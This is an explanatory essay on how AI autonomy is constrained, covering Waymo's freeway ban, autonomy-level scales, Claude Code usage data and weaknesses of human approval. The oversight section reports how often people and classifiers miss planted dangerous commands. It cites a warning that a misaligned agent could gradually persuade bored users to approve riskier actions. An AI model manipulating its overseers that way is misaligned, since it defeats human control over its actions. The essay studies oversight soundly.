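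Regulators can limit a fast system without slowing it down, as they have in finance. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated high-speed trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly. Programs still place orders without human approval, but the pauses give people time to look at what is happening before the losses grow.

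Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but it is much harder to establish whether a social media feed made someone depressed. Harm from AI agents could be easy or hard to trace. A payment to the wrong account leaves a clear record, while thousands of slightly unfair hiring decisions may go unnoticed.

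### Cautious institutions and quick individuals

Medicine and criminal justice have adopted AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods and used few inputs.

One hospital tool shows why caution can be sensible. Epic, an American medical software company, sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected its detection of cases doctors already suspected.

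The AI Futures Project replies that hospitals and courts are the most careful users, but the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. Badly controlled AI can stay on the market. In July 2025, after an update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions once it was restored.

The project also argues that professionals took up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. These figures date from 2024 and 2025. One of the project's members, a doctor, says that he and his colleagues often type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask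 whether they have missed anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures exaggerate how much people rely on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a national tariff formula from a chatbot in one sitting.

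The project's evidence shows fast adoption but not much autonomy. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still writes the prescription and is responsible for the result. However, informal use weakens some of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, because a hospital cannot audit a tool it doesn't know its doctors are using.

Radiology suggests that AI does not necessarily gain authority by becoming highly capable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 Narayanan presented slides, based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, with projections that the profession would grow for decades. He added that this growth did not seem to be due to any known ability in which radiologists outperform AI.

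Aggressive adopters set the pace for an industry only where their competitors have to match them. A share-trading firm that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't, as Branwen's argument about agents predicts. But a hospital is unlikely to lose patients to a rival that lets AI prescribe drugs without human approval, especially if the law forbids the practice.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the fullest test so far of autonomy within limits. They make decisions on public roads for hours with no driver, and regulators can take away their permission to operate. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain, a car does all the driving under specific conditions and needs no one to take over. At level 5, it could drive anywhere. Google's sister company Waymo runs level 4 cars.

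The permitted conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, may include certain districts, road types, speeds and weather. The company chooses conditions in which it can show that the car works, and regulators can add restrictions to its permit. The boundary of the service area is easy to enforce because it is marked on the car's map. Other boundaries change from day to day. If workers close a lane with cones, for example, the car's software has to detect the closure.

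Narayanan and Kapoor think the more careful self-driving car companies have done better because of their caution. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Four companies are too few to prove the point, and the fourth, Tesla, has stayed in business despite lawsuits and accusations that it tests unfinished software on its customers.

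Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do over the same distance. The company makes these comparisons itself, and they provide less evidence about deaths because fatal crashes are rare. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

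Despite this record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV acted after three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. The DMV did so because workers were present in the construction zones. A car can endanger workers without hitting anyone, so crash figures alone may not reveal this kind of failure.

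The DMV's order changed Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere while continuing its city rides. It had offered freeway rides in five of the 13 areas where it operated (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

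Waymo was allowed to drive in more places as it gained trust, from a few districts to many cities and then freeways, and in fewer after it failed. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions can take power back from a capable system. But the first correction did not work. After Waymo cars entered construction zones in May, the company restricted their driving and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June, yet cars entered construction zones again in November. Learning from failures is acceptable when each failure is small, but it would be a poor way to control a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

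The cars were also unusually easy to restrict. One company operates them all, they need a permit, and anyone can see how they drive. Regulators have none of these advantages with an AI model that people have copied onto thousands of private computers. Waymo's growth is weak evidence that AI is heading towards open-ended aims, because its cars now drive on more roads but do no other kind of work.

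### How much autonomy people give software agents

Software agents need no comparable permit, so developers and users mostly decide how independently the agents work. Researchers have long graded machines by their level of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling underwater machines. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels based on the user's role. The table applies them to an agent that arranges a business trip.

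| Level | User's role | Arranging the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the trip and asks the agent to look up flights |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent compares flights while the user chooses a hotel, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and books the trip, but asks which departure time the user prefers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent makes the choices and stops only for a password or permission to pay |
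| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same agent could work at any of the five levels, depending on when its developer makes it stop and ask. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting, much as Waymo needs permission for a new type of road.

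*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, using public information rather than tests. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Business agents worked at level 1 or 2 while staff set them up, but often at levels 3 to 5 afterwards, when an event such as a new email could start them with nobody present. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act alone had none.

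The project's website, the AI Agent Index, also reports that developers had disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous products. Companies may run tests they don't publish, but customers were still buying highly autonomous agents without seeing evidence that anyone could control them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market rewards good control.

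A system can reach a high level on this scale without having open-ended aims. Staufer and colleagues place several products at level 5, but a browser agent reaches that level if its user cannot steer it during a task, even if the task is to fill in one form. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a fully autonomous system could do every task without any oversight, and states that no such agents are in operation yet.

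Usage data show people giving agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. But the longest one in a thousand stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat.

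The growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This supports the view that more capable models are not automatically given more autonomy. It also means much of the limit was habit, which can change without any advance in AI.

New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in, though they may also have been giving it harder tasks.

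Anthropic also used a Claude model to classify about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, but the real share is probably lower because the model sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person. Human involvement was also less common in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in simple ones (87%). Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and undo.

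Use has grown since then. In a later report covering the period to April 2026, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user.

### Why approving every step becomes a formality

Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who spent 30 seconds on each request would spend 50 minutes a day on them and see a dangerous one about once every ten working days. Most people would soon stop reading the requests carefully.

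Researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare faults, a job they do badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company also hired a research firm to test 1,053 people on coding work. In each session, the firm replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command, which participants rejected only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

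An automatic check, in which an AI classifier judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give the full comparison.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person clicking through requests adds almost nothing to a reasonably good automatic check.

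Anthropic wanted to make automatic checking the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Evidence from real use also favored automatic checks. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. This comparison is limited because it covers only flagged sessions and an AI model graded the harm.

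In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers. This made the agent more autonomous, since people no longer approved each step, but the check still blocks some actions outright, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and returns control to the user after repeated blocks. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although a check that misses 11% of dangerous commands falls far short of aviation standards. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

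People do pay attention when a decision is worth their time. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. So human approval is likely to work better for a few large decisions than for hundreds of small ones. But Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could take advantage of bored users by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

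### Reviewing the finished work

A company can stop approving each action an AI takes and still have people check the result before using it. Two 2026 studies of programmers suggest that this checking limits what companies gain from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests that quality held up, but the measure misses any mistakes that nobody noticed.

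Narayanan observes that companies where AI writes nearly all the code release software only moderately faster. Slow review may be part of the reason. Programmers may also be putting more into each release, or using AI to write code that nobody needs.

Human review limits how much of an agent's work takes effect, as long as companies insist on it. But that limit also gives companies a reason to hand the reviewing to AI, as AI laboratories are already tempted to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to discourage companies, because a system that handles a long job from start to finish is harder for people to understand and control.

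### Military AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting caution are weaker in war, which they left out of their argument. An army's enemies cannot sue it for a faulty weapon, and secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Fighting also favours autonomy, because a drone whose radio link is jammed has to give up its mission or continue without an operator. The AI Futures Project lists the military, governments and AI companies as the three groups whose use of AI matters most. It notes that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

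International rules are still at an early stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty, and both the United States and Russia have resisted one.
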